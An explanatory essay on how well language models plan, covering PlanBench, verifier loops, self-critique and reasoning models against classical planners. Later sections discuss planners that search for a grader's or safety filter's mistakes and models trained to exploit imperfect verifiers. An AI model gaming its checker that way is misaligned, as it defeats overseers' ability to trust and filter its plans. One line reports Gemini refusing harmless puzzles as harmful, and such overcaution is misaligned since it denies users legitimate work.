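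GPT-4's score fell from 34% to 4% with the misleading words and to 2% with the random strings. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that later models did no better. The next table gives the number of problems, out of 600, that some leading models of 2023 and 2024 solved.

| Model | Blocksworld, no example | Blocksworld, one example | Mystery, no example | Mystery, one example |
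|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 206 | 1 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 241 | 138 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 213 | 170 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 289 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 346 | 0 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 284 | 5 | 21 |

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro has no Mystery score because it refused to answer, on the grounds that a response would be harmful. The puzzle's wording evidently triggered the refusal, rather than the puzzle itself.

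Kambhampati attributes the collapse to "approximate retrieval". On this view, a language model rebuilds likely text word by word from patterns in its training data, rather than looking up stored plans as a database would. This works when a problem resembles familiar ones and fails when the familiar words are gone.

Other results fit this account. A program that searches outward from the starting state finds short plans first, but GPT-4 was not clearly better at problems with short solutions. If a search runs out of options, it also establishes that no plan exists. When Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati gave models 100 problems with impossible goals, the models that predate reasoning models almost never reported that no plan existed.

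The companion study also regraded GPT-4's Blocksworld plans under more forgiving rules. The most lenient version ignored all preconditions and let no action undo an earlier one. A plan to put the orange block on the red one then passes if "stack orange on red" appears anywhere in it. About 39% of the plans still failed, so they were missing an action that is almost spelled out in the goal.

The renaming test alone does not prove that the models never searched. A model might search but need familiar words to keep track of the state, as many people would. The volunteers only saw the ordinary version, so there is no human score for comparison. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati gave GPT-4 a prompt that included a translation of the Mystery terms back into Blocksworld. If GPT-4 could translate the problem, solve it and translate the answer back, it should have scored close to its usual 34%, but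 it scored 10%. This is evidence against the idea that GPT-4 could plan well and was only confused by the vocabulary. But the same result would be expected if it could do each step separately but had no room to do them in sequence before starting to answer.

### Does fixed computation rule out planning?

A more theoretical argument is based on that lack of room. Language models write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. The amount of computation per token grows with the length of the text, but it does not depend on how hard the question is.

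Kambhampati and his coauthors conclude in *Position* that a language model "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". They imagine asking a model whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. No procedure can settle every such question, because a search for a proof may run forever if there is none. Yet the model answers yes or no as quickly as it would answer any other question.

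Planning in general is also hard. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. It is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. With n facts that can each be true or false, there are 2ⁿ possible states, and even the shortest plan can be exponentially long.

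Bylander's proof includes a memory-saving method for checking whether one state can lead to another within N actions. It tries every possible state as a midpoint and checks each half of the path in the same way. Each split halves the number of actions, so the method only has to store about log₂ N states at once, but it may have to try a vast number of midpoints.

A transformer that answers immediately cannot do anything like this. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) reviews earlier proofs that everything such a transformer can compute falls in a small class of problems called TC⁰. Circuits of simple logic gates can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. If some standard conjectures are true, TC⁰ does not include deciding whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets. This is the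 simplest form of planning, with points as states and streets as actions.

A model can, however, write out intermediate steps before it answers, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the text serves as working memory. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a transformer with suitable weights can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t tokens.

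The difficult part is reading the machine's tape, because the transformer has no tape. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains how the construction works around this. The tokens record what the machine did at each step. The transformer adds up the past movements to find the machine's current position, looks for the last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol it wrote then.

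How much a chain of thought helps depends on its length. If the number of tokens grows only logarithmically with the input's length, the model gains very little. If it grows in proportion to the input's length, the model can imitate any finite-state machine. With a polynomial number of tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly shows that T written steps are enough to compute whatever a circuit of size T can.

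A polynomial chain still cannot solve every planning problem unless P equals PSPACE, which few researchers believe. But the same limit applies to LAMA, Fast Downward and any other program that has to finish in polynomial time. A more serious gap in the reply is that these theorems show what some set of weights could compute, not that training finds such weights. Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating the theory to real trained models a central challenge for the field.

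The fixed-computation argument also explains the PlanBench scores poorly. Blocksworld is one of the easy cases, since taking every tower apart and rebuilding always works, and these problems have at most five blocks. Even a model that answers directly writes its plan one token at a time, so it does more computation for each action. The argument rules out solving arbitrary planning problems in a single step, but it is little reason to expect a model to fail on two-thirds of problems this small.

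### Teaching a method by example

If written steps add computation, asking a model for them should help it plan. The companion study tested this with an example that listed the state before and after every action. The number of problems GPT-4 solved rose from 206 to 214 in ordinary Blocksworld and from 26 to 54 in the Mystery version.

In one experiment in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave models problems in which all the blocks started on the table and the goal was a single tower of 3 to 20 blocks. Solving these problems only requires finding the bottom block and stacking the others in the order given. The prompts ranged from a general instruction to worked examples of this exact kind of problem. The table shows the share of 261 problems that each model solved.

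| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 4% | 19% | 10% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5% | 21% | 10% |
| Examples that justify each action, a format that suits any PDDL domain | 7% | 15% | 5% |
| Examples of unstacking everything and rebuilding, which works for all of Blocksworld | 51% | 37% | 37% |
| Examples of building one tower from the table | 59% | 41% | 25% |

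Stechly and her coauthors concluded that the models were matching patterns and had not learned a procedure. They argued that meaningful gains required a person to write examples very close to the test problems, and that accuracy fell quickly as the towers grew taller than those in the examples. Their own figures make the need for such close examples less clear-cut. The unstack-and-rebuild examples, which apply to every Blocksworld problem, helped GPT-4 almost as much as the narrowest examples did and helped Claude 3 Opus more.

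The decline with size is harder to dismiss, but it has more than one possible cause. A tower of 20 blocks takes 38 actions, so a model that had learned the method perfectly but got 2% of its actions wrong would finish it only 46% of the time.

Stechly and her coauthors used arithmetic to test whether accumulating errors explained the failures. They wrote long expressions that a model could simplify one operation at a time, with every intermediate result between 1 and 9. There are 118 possible operations of this kind, and all five models tested got every one right. GPT-4 Turbo still failed on longer expressions, so they concluded that accumulating errors were not the cause in this task. But simplifying an expression also requires choosing the right part to work on and copying the rest correctly, and the 118 isolated operations tested neither skill.

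### Small problems, one attempt and no tools

In a footnote, Kambhampati recalls joking that if GPT-4 ever went rogue, people could stop it by giving it a simple planning problem. The joke is a short version of the ceiling argument, and the tests support part of it. When asked for a complete plan, models from 2022 to mid-2024 often failed at puzzles that most people can solve, and they failed at almost all of them when researchers changed the names used in the puzzles.

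The problems were very small. This makes the failures more striking, but it also limited what the main test set could show about stronger models. In September 2024, o1-preview solved 98% of the ordinary version, which left little room to measure further improvement.

Each model also had only one attempt per problem, at a setting that makes it give its most likely answer. A model that solves a third of problems this way could do much better with several attempts. If each attempt had an independent one-in-three chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one valid plan about 98% of the time. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the actual figure would be lower, and someone would still need a way to recognize the valid plan.

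Scores also depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-4 solved 206 problems when the prompt was in English and included one example, but only 75 when it used PDDL. GPT-4 Turbo solved 241 without an example and 138 with one. Neither of a model's two scores is a better measure of its planning ability than the other.

The models also had no tools, so they could not run a planner or write a search program. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati note that language models are typically very good at translating problems between formats. The planner Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each. A model that could translate a problem into PDDL and pass it to Fast Downward would not need to search for a plan itself.

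PlanBench also leaves out the part of planning that language models do best. The companion study divides planning into finding out which actions are available and putting them in a workable order, and it says language models have an advantage in the first because of their broad knowledge. Every PlanBench prompt lists all the available actions, so the scores measure only the ability to order them. A plan that works because its author knows a bank's password depends almost entirely on finding out which actions are available.

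## How much does an outside checker add to a model's plans?

PlanBench gave each model one attempt and no help, but its makers do not recommend using language models that way. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, the position paper that also contains the fixed-computation argument, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) say that a model can neither plan nor check plans by itself. They still think it can be very useful to a planning system, because its training text covers so much that it can guess at a plan for nearly any problem, and some of the guesses are good. They compare it to a "doddering know-it-all" and propose that other software should check its guesses.

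### The LLM-Modulo loop

Their design, called LLM-Modulo, works as follows:

1. The user describes the problem. The model can help fill in details that the user left out.
2. The model writes a complete candidate plan.
3. The model, or a separate program, translates the plan into the format that each critic needs.
4. A set of critics tests the plan. *Hard* critics check correctness, such as whether each action is possible and whether the plan stays within its budget. *Soft* critics judge style and the user's preferences.
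5. If a hard critic rejects the plan, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the model tries again. The prompt may say only that the plan was wrong, or it may list the faults or suggest a repair.
6. The plan leaves the loop once every hard critic accepts it. If that never happens, the loop gives up after a set number of rounds.

The hard critic can be the verifier VAL for a PDDL problem, and it might be a simulator or a set of software tests for other problems. A language model can serve as a soft critic, but Kambhampati and colleagues do not rely on one to judge correctness.

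Human experts help build the critics, once for each type of problem, but nobody guides the model between rounds. A person who keeps prompting a model until its answer looks right may be supplying the answer. Psychologists call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

If the hard critics are sound, every plan the loop outputs is valid under the critics' description of the world. That description can leave things out. For example, VAL will pass a plan to lift a block that is glued to the table if the PDDL file doesn't mention the glue. The loop may also fail to produce a plan, because the critics can only select from the plans the model proposes.

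Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a classical planner may be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems it can handle. They think the loop between model and checker is useful for problems that no planner accepts as input, such as NASA mission planning, where specialists and programs each check a plan for problems in their own area and can at most report that they found none.

### Two case studies

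The position paper supports the design with two sets of results. The first comes from the companion study to PlanBench. Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 problems that GPT-4 had already failed in each of three domains. VAL checked each new attempt and reported its faults, for up to 15 rounds.

| Domain | Solved at first | Solved with VAL's feedback | Average rounds when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
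| Blocksworld | 0 of 50 | 41 of 50 | 3.7 |
| Logistics | 0 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 3.3 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 7.0 |

The position paper describes the first row as an improvement to 82%, but that figure understates the result because it leaves out the problems GPT-4 could already solve. If the 50 were typical of GPT-4's failures, the loop would solve about 88% of all the Blocksworld problems, compared with 34% for GPT-4 alone. By the same arithmetic, the loop would raise Logistics from 14% to 74% and Mystery Blocksworld from 4% to 14%. A separate experiment supports the Blocksworld estimate. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 random Blocksworld problems alone and 88 with VAL.

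GPT-4's invalid plans were still of some use. In the companion study, they served as starting points for LPG, a classical planner that repairs draft plans. In Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's draft and 15.8 when it started from nothing. In Logistics, the averages were 51 and 78. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4's drafts saved no steps. A score that counts only fully correct plans therefore leaves out the help that a partly correct plan can provide to a system able to repair it.

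TravelPlanner is a test in which a model writes an itinerary that has to respect a budget and other constraints. In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) used the test's own scoring rules as critics to check each itinerary, and allowed ten rounds for each of 180 requests. GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 4.4% to 20.6%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from zero to 5%.

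Without critics, GPT-4 Turbo satisfied 85% of the common-sense constraints, such as not recommending the same restaurant twice, but only 26% of its itineraries satisfied all of them. Critics help here because they point out the few constraints that are still broken. But these critics checked exactly the rules that decided the final score, and few real travelers have a program that can check their plans this way. Such a program may not be hard to build, since Gundawar and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write the code for most of the critics, and the code typically needed only small corrections.

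### Reasoning models in the loop

A model that makes better guesses should gain more from the same checker. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, tested this with OpenAI's o1-preview on five sets of problems that were difficult for the model. The Blocksworld problems needed at least 20 actions. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can get them permanently stuck. Graph coloring means giving each point in a network a different color from its neighbors. The loop ran for at most ten rounds and stopped early if the gains leveled off. The last two columns show the total cost divided by the number of problems solved, a calculation that is not in the paper.

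| Task | Problems | Solved alone | Solved in the loop | Total cost alone | Total cost in the loop | Cost per solution alone | Cost per solution in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, long plans | 110 | 24% | 98% | $52 | $139 | $2.00 | $1.29 |
| Sokoban | 55 | 13% | 44% | $43 | $203 | $6.13 | $8.47 |
| Graph coloring | 50 | 64% | 94% | $27 | $56 | $0.83 | $1.19 |
| TravelPlanner | 180 | 10% | 65% | $68 | $432 | $3.79 | $3.69 |
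| Trips to ten cities | 200 | 4% | 16% | $131 | $535 | $16.41 | $17.27 |

The loop cost two to six times as much as a single attempt at each problem, but it also produced many more solutions. The cost per solution fell in two of the tasks and never rose by as much as 50%. Anyone willing to pay for single attempts could therefore get several times as many plans at a similar price per plan.

The checker could not make up for a model that proposed poor plans. With o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, adding the checker raised the success rate only from 1% to 10% on the Blocksworld problems and from 11% to 13% on Sokoban. Scheduling meetings in a calendar was an easier task. GPT-4o mini, a small model that is not a reasoning model, solved 97% of those problems in up to 50 rounds with the checker for $2.48, while o1-mini alone solved 94% for $2.70.

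### Can a model check its own plans?

The loop would be much easier to use if the model could also be the hard critic. Many researchers expected this to work because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4 on 100 problems in each of four tasks, including the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Each loop had up to 15 rounds.

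| Task | GPT-4, one attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound verifier reports the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 37% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% |

Self-checking made results worse in three of the four tasks. In graph coloring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected more than 95% of the correct solutions it was shown. It sometimes found a correct answer, rejected it and finished with a wrong one.

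Self-checking helped GPT-4 in ordinary Blocksworld, but the model often approved invalid plans. In the 2023 experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues, it approved its final plan for 92 of the 100 problems, and 38 of those plans, or about 41%, were invalid.

In the Google DeepMind study *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (December 2025), Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues got a much more favorable result. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the PlanBench Blocksworld problems rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when it criticized its own plans and took a majority vote of five critiques. With a real verifier checking its plans, it scored 91.5%. Self-critique also raised the score from 61% to 93% in Logistics and from 22% to 38% in Mystery Blocksworld.

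The models in this study were from October 2024, newer than GPT-4 but not reasoning models. How much they improved depended somewhat on their quality. In Blocksworld, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68% to 89.5%, while the much smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve.

The prompt seems to have mattered more. The model's planning prompt contained 16 solved examples in PDDL, whereas GPT-4's had one in English. The critique prompt then told the model to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, check whether they held and write out the resulting state, which is essentially what VAL does. Bohnet and colleagues removed the parts of the critique prompt step by step and tested each version on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks.

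| Critique prompt | Solved before any critique | Solved after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt with worked examples, majority of five critiques | 57% | 85% |
| The same with one critique | 56% | 80% |
| Also without worked examples | 56% | 80% |
| Also without the definition of the domain | 56% | 74% |
| Also without the three-step procedure | 55% | 64% |
| Also without the instruction to verify each action | 56% | 58% |

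Nearly all of the gain disappears when the prompt only asks the model to think the plan through. The study also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro using English prompts with a single example and the critique templates from the GPT-4 experiments. Self-critique then raised its score from 18.5% to 19.2%. With PDDL prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, self-critique raised the score from 39% to 65%. Much of the disagreement between the two groups is therefore about how to prompt the model.

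The tasks also differ. The DeepMind study covered only planning problems, whose rules specify what to check at every step, while two of the four tasks in the GPT-4 experiments were not planning problems. This difference cannot explain the improvement in Mystery Blocksworld, a planning problem on which GPT-4's self-critique had failed completely.

These results contradict the position paper's general claim that models cannot improve by criticizing their own plans, but they do not make a language model a sound verifier. The most common error was still approving an invalid plan, and on problems with up to seven blocks, using a real verifier raised the share solved from 80% to 93%. The method also requires an explicit list of actions and preconditions, which nobody has for a plan to start a company or win a war.

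### How much steering comes from selection?

If one in 20 of the plans a model writes for a problem is valid, and the attempts are independent, the chance that 45 attempts all fail is 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10%. With a sound verifier to pick out the valid plans, the model will therefore produce a usable plan in 45 attempts about 90% of the time, although a test that allowed one attempt would probably record a failure.

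If a verifier accepts one in 20 of a model's plans, selection adds log₂(20), or about 4.3 bits, of optimization relative to the model's own output. The model usually contributes more. The solution to the Sussman anomaly scores 25 bits when measured against every possible list of six actions. If a model writes lists of six actions and finds this solution in 20 attempts on average, the model supplies about 20.7 of those bits and the verifier supplies the other 4.3.

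Each additional bit from selection requires twice as many attempts, so 800 attempts provide at most about 9.6 bits. Selection can therefore help a model that sometimes gets a problem right, but it is impractical for guessing a 50-bit password.

Real attempts are also far from independent. Stechly and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4 the same question, without feedback, until a sound verifier accepted an answer. The last column of the next table shows the result we would expect if attempts were independent and every problem in a task were equally hard.

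| Task | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 25 attempts | 25 attempts if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 28% | 42% | 72% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 40% | 44% | 99% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 68% | 72% | over 99.9% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 9% | 14% | 64% |

A score of 40% is an average over problems the model nearly always solves, problems it nearly always fails, and problems it solves only some of the time. Repeated attempts mostly help with the last group.

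Stechly and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of the loop comes from having enough guesses and a sound verifier, and that the content of the feedback hardly matters. Their figures support this for three of the tasks. But in Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved 60% of the problems when told only that its plan was wrong and 87% when told the first error.

Feedback mattered even more in a later experiment with TravelPlanner. In *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, solved 5.6% of the problems in one attempt and 55.6% with up to 800 separate attempts and a program to check them. If every problem had been equally hard and every attempt independent, 800 attempts would have solved practically all of them.

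An evolutionary search was then tested with the same maximum of 800 plans. The program scores each plan and lists the constraints it breaks. The model comments on these faults in the role of a critic, then writes an improved plan in the role of an author. It can draw on up to five earlier plans at once, and plans with higher scores are more likely to be chosen. Four groups of plans develop separately and pass their best plans to one another. This method solved 95.6% of the problems, and a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, solved the rest.

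The second premise of the ceiling argument is that a plan can contain no more steering than its planner can supply. If "the planner" means a single attempt by Gemini 1.5 Flash, these results refute the premise, because the same model wrote all the plans in the system that solved 95.6% of the problems. Counting the checker, the search method and the budget as parts of the planner would save the premise. But then the PlanBench scores are no longer evidence that the planner is weak, because they measure the model alone.

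Kambhampati and colleagues argued in one paper that language models cannot plan, but they did not present this as reassurance. In the same paper, they explained how to build a planning system around the models. They saw no obvious harm to society in this, "unless of course the plans are aimed at achieving malicious goals".

A model's planning ability limits its plans less when a checker can test them. A hacker can run a candidate attack against a copy of the target software as often as necessary, and a computer can check a mathematical proof. But the only way to test a plan to take over a country is to carry it out. The case for a limit is therefore weakest for goals that someone can rehearse easily and in private.

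### Plans that fool the checker

Most checkers for real-world plans would be imperfect, and having the model make more attempts does not fix that. Suppose a checker accepts every valid plan but also 1% of invalid ones. If one plan in 20 is valid, 84% of the plans it accepts will be valid. If only one in 1,000 is valid, the figure drops to 9%, and if only one in a million is valid, nearly every accepted plan will be invalid.

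A checker that wrongly accepts a share *e* of invalid plans can multiply the odds that a plan is valid by at most 1/*e*. If *e* is 1%, the limit is a factor of 100, or 6.6 bits, however many plans the model writes. A sound verifier has no such limit because it never accepts an invalid plan.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed the effect in computer programs. They had models write programs until one passed a small set of tests, then ran that program on a much larger set. One program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list. It passed the small set, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the larger one because it turned decimals into integers.

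Weaker models wrote more of these false successes. Some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their programs that passed the small set were wrong. Extra attempts could even do harm, because models solve the easy problems early and later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in this part of the study.

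The same kind of selection probably explains why GPT-4 approved a much larger share of invalid plans in one experiment than in another. When Stechly and colleagues asked it to judge 500 Blocksworld plans, it wrongly passed 19% of the invalid ones. In the 2023 self-critique loop, it passed 38 of the 45 invalid final plans, or 84%. That loop stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan, so an invalid plan was most likely to become final if GPT-4 had wrongly approved it.

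The planners in these experiments were not trying to fool the checkers. Alex Turner has argued that the problem becomes much worse when the planner aims for a high grade. He imagines an AI that proposes plans for making diamonds and a grader that predicts how many diamonds each plan will yield. If the AI aims for the highest possible grade, it has a reason to look for the grader's mistakes, because a plan that makes the grader wrongly predict an enormous number of diamonds will score higher than any genuine plan for making them.

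The *optimizer's curse* affects anyone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value. Estimates contain errors, and the chosen option tends to be one whose value was overestimated. Turner thinks this does little harm when a person compares three research projects but a great deal when a powerful search covers a vast range of plans, because that range probably includes a plan that the checker wrongly rates highly. A more intelligent checker would not necessarily help, because checking is easier than planning only when the planner isn't working against the checker.

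His argument applies to a planner that pursues the grade itself. A language model in an LLM-Modulo loop may not have that aim, and 15 rounds of blind resampling apply less than 4 bits of selection. Evolutionary search applies more selection because each new plan builds on earlier ones that scored well. Training can apply even more, and Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained on feedback from imperfect verifiers may learn to exploit the verifiers' weaknesses.

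A flawed checker has mixed effects on the ceiling argument. Many of the plans it accepts will fail, which limits how reliably a weak model can reach a difficult goal. But people trying to stop dangerous plans would also depend on a checker. If a system keeps rewriting a plan until a safety filter accepts it, the final plan may be harmless, or it may be dangerous in a way the filter cannot detect.

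People also miss errors in a model's plans. In the companion study, Valmeekam and colleagues showed GPT-4's suggestions to 48 volunteers who were solving Blocksworld problems. Three of them accepted an invalid suggestion as correct, even though the puzzles had at most five blocks and the model had no reason to deceive them.

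## How well do reasoning models plan on formal tests?

An outside checker can only choose among the plans a model proposes, so the result still depends heavily on how well the model plans by itself. The third premise of the ceiling argument, that language models are weak planners, came from tests of models that answered more or less directly. Kambhampati's group tested o1-preview, a reasoning model, on PlanBench within a week of the model's release in September 2024, at a cost of almost $1,900.

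### The first reasoning model

Valmeekam and colleagues reported that o1-preview solved 587 of 600 standard Blocksworld problems (97.8%), compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model. On Mystery Blocksworld, it solved 52.8%, while every earlier model had scored below 5%. Because the Mystery wording might have been in o1-preview's training data, the group wrote another version that used random strings as names. They also tested the smaller o1-mini on all three versions and o1-preview on Logistics problems.

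| Test, without a solved example | Problems | o1-preview | o1-mini | Seconds per problem, o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 600 | 97.8% | 56.6% | 40 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 600 | 52.8% | 19.1% | 83 |
| Blocksworld with random names | 600 | 37.3% | 3.5% | 111 |
| Logistics | 200 | 94% | – | 84 |
| Logistics with random names | 200 | 52% | – | 167 |

The group had described earlier models as approximate retrievers, but it called o1-preview an approximate reasoner. It guessed that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to improve the model's choice of reasoning steps. A hundred problems cost about $42 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4, while running Fast Downward cost practically nothing.

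The score of o1-preview fell to 24% on the 110 long Blocksworld problems that the group also used to test the LLM-Modulo loop. These problems needed 20 to 40 actions, and most of the ones that o1-preview solved on its own needed fewer than 28. A constant rate of mistakes per action cannot explain a fall this large, because the model's 97.8% on problems of 2 to 16 actions would then imply at least 64% on problems of 40 actions. Either mistakes became more frequent as the number of blocks grew, or the model reached a limit on how much it could reason. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that such a limit was at least partly responsible, because the amount of reasoning leveled off on harder problems, as if OpenAI had capped it in the preview version.

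The group also gave o1-preview the 100 problems with impossible goals, which earlier models had almost never recognized. Each goal contains one extra "x on y" demand that makes it unreachable. Any consistent arrangement of blocks can be reached from any other, so a model can spot these cases by checking whether the goal contradicts itself, without any search. o1-preview recognized 27% of them, returned an empty plan for 19%, and wrote a full, necessarily wrong plan for the other 54%. With random names it recognized 16%, but it also declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. If half the problems in a set had no solution, it would therefore be right only about 58% of the time when it called a problem impossible. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues later found the same weakness in tasks stated in ordinary language.

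Blocksworld and Logistics are also computationally easy, since a program can decide in polynomial time whether a plan exists. Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, is PSPACE-complete. On its own, o1-preview scored 13% on 55 small Sokoban puzzles, which had one to four boxes and grids no larger than ten squares by ten. Llama 3.1 405B solved none of them.

### 360 new competition tasks

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested reasoning models and classical planners on the same hard tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. They generated 45 new tasks for each domain, so that no model could have seen them in training, and kept the competition's range of sizes. The largest tasks have 477 blocks, 470 elevator passengers or 78 Sokoban boxes.

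Each prompt contained the PDDL files for the task, a checklist of common mistakes, and two solved examples from other domains. The models had no tools and one attempt per task, and VAL checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. They included the usual baseline, LAMA, and two winners from the 2023 competition, Scorpion Maidu and DecStar. Corrêa and colleagues then repeated the test with obfuscated tasks, in which random strings replaced every name. The table lists the language models by how many of the 360 standard tasks they solved.

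| Model | Standard tasks solved | Obfuscated tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Changing the names in a task doesn't affect the classical planners. LAMA solved 204 tasks, DecStar 227 and Scorpion Maidu 234. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all three on the standard tasks and came within three tasks of Scorpion Maidu on the obfuscated ones. GPT-5 roughly matched LAMA. OpenAI's models went from 20 tasks with GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, to 205 with GPT-5, released that August. Corrêa and his coauthors attribute the jump to training aimed at problems that require reasoning.

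Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu comes from a few domains.

| Domain, 45 tasks each | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 18 | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile: paint a floor with robots | 10 | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
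| Miconic: run an elevator | 45 | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers: collect samples and images | 34 | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner: collect spanners, tighten nuts | 15 | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport: deliver packages | 33 | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36 more tasks than the planner Scorpion Maidu in Childsnack and Spanner together, but 25 fewer in the other six domains (156 to 181). Childsnack and Spanner, Gemini's best domains, both reward repeating a simple routine many times. In Spanner, an agent walks to a gate and needs enough spanners to tighten the nuts there, so it can pick up every spanner it passes. A person or a language model can notice this from the description. The planner LAMA, which has to find it by general-purpose search, never produced a Spanner plan longer than 21 actions.

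The models lag in Rovers and Sokoban. LAMA solved more than twice as many Rovers tasks as Gemini 3.1 Pro. These tasks involve up to 29 vehicles that travel, take samples and photographs, and transmit data, and they are harder to solve with a single routine. Sokoban requires foreseeing which pushes would trap a box. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models' performance on simplified Sokoban puzzles fell consistently when a solution needed more than 25 moves. Access to planning software helped only modestly. They suggest that these results reflect a fundamental limit on how far ahead the models can plan.

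The competition results are hard to reconcile with a general limit of about 25 moves. Several valid plans in that test had more than 200 actions, and GPT-5 wrote one with 1,729 actions for an elevator task. A model that got one action in a thousand wrong would finish a plan of that length without a mistake only 18% of the time. Differences between the tasks probably explain the discrepancy. An elevator can always go back for a passenger, so a long elevator plan consists of many small decisions, none of which can ruin the rest.

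The overall ranking is also somewhat uncertain. A lead of 11 tasks out of 360 is small when each model has one attempt, and scores within a domain varied by several tasks for no evident reason. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved 35 Blocksworld tasks with normal names and 39 with random strings. The ranking also depends on the choice of planner. Choosing the best of the three classical planners for each domain would have given 253 solved tasks, eight more than Gemini 3.1 Pro solved.

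The planners also needed far less hardware. They typically solved a task within seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. Corrêa and his coauthors estimate that the language models used orders of magnitude more energy. These differences affect which tool a logistics company should buy, but they are much less relevant to the ceiling argument, which concerns what plans a model can write at all.

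### Does the effect of names still show retrieval?

Early models scored lower when the names in planning problems were obfuscated, which was the strongest evidence that they retrieved plans rather than working them out. Scores still fall when the names change, and some researchers draw the same conclusion. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) says in a brief review of the field that the drops confirm that recent progress rests on world knowledge rather than symbolic search.

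That reading fits some models better than others. DeepSeek-R1 lost 41% of its successes to obfuscation and GPT-5 lost 26%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less than 6%. Gemini's remaining 231 solutions do not depend on what the words mean.

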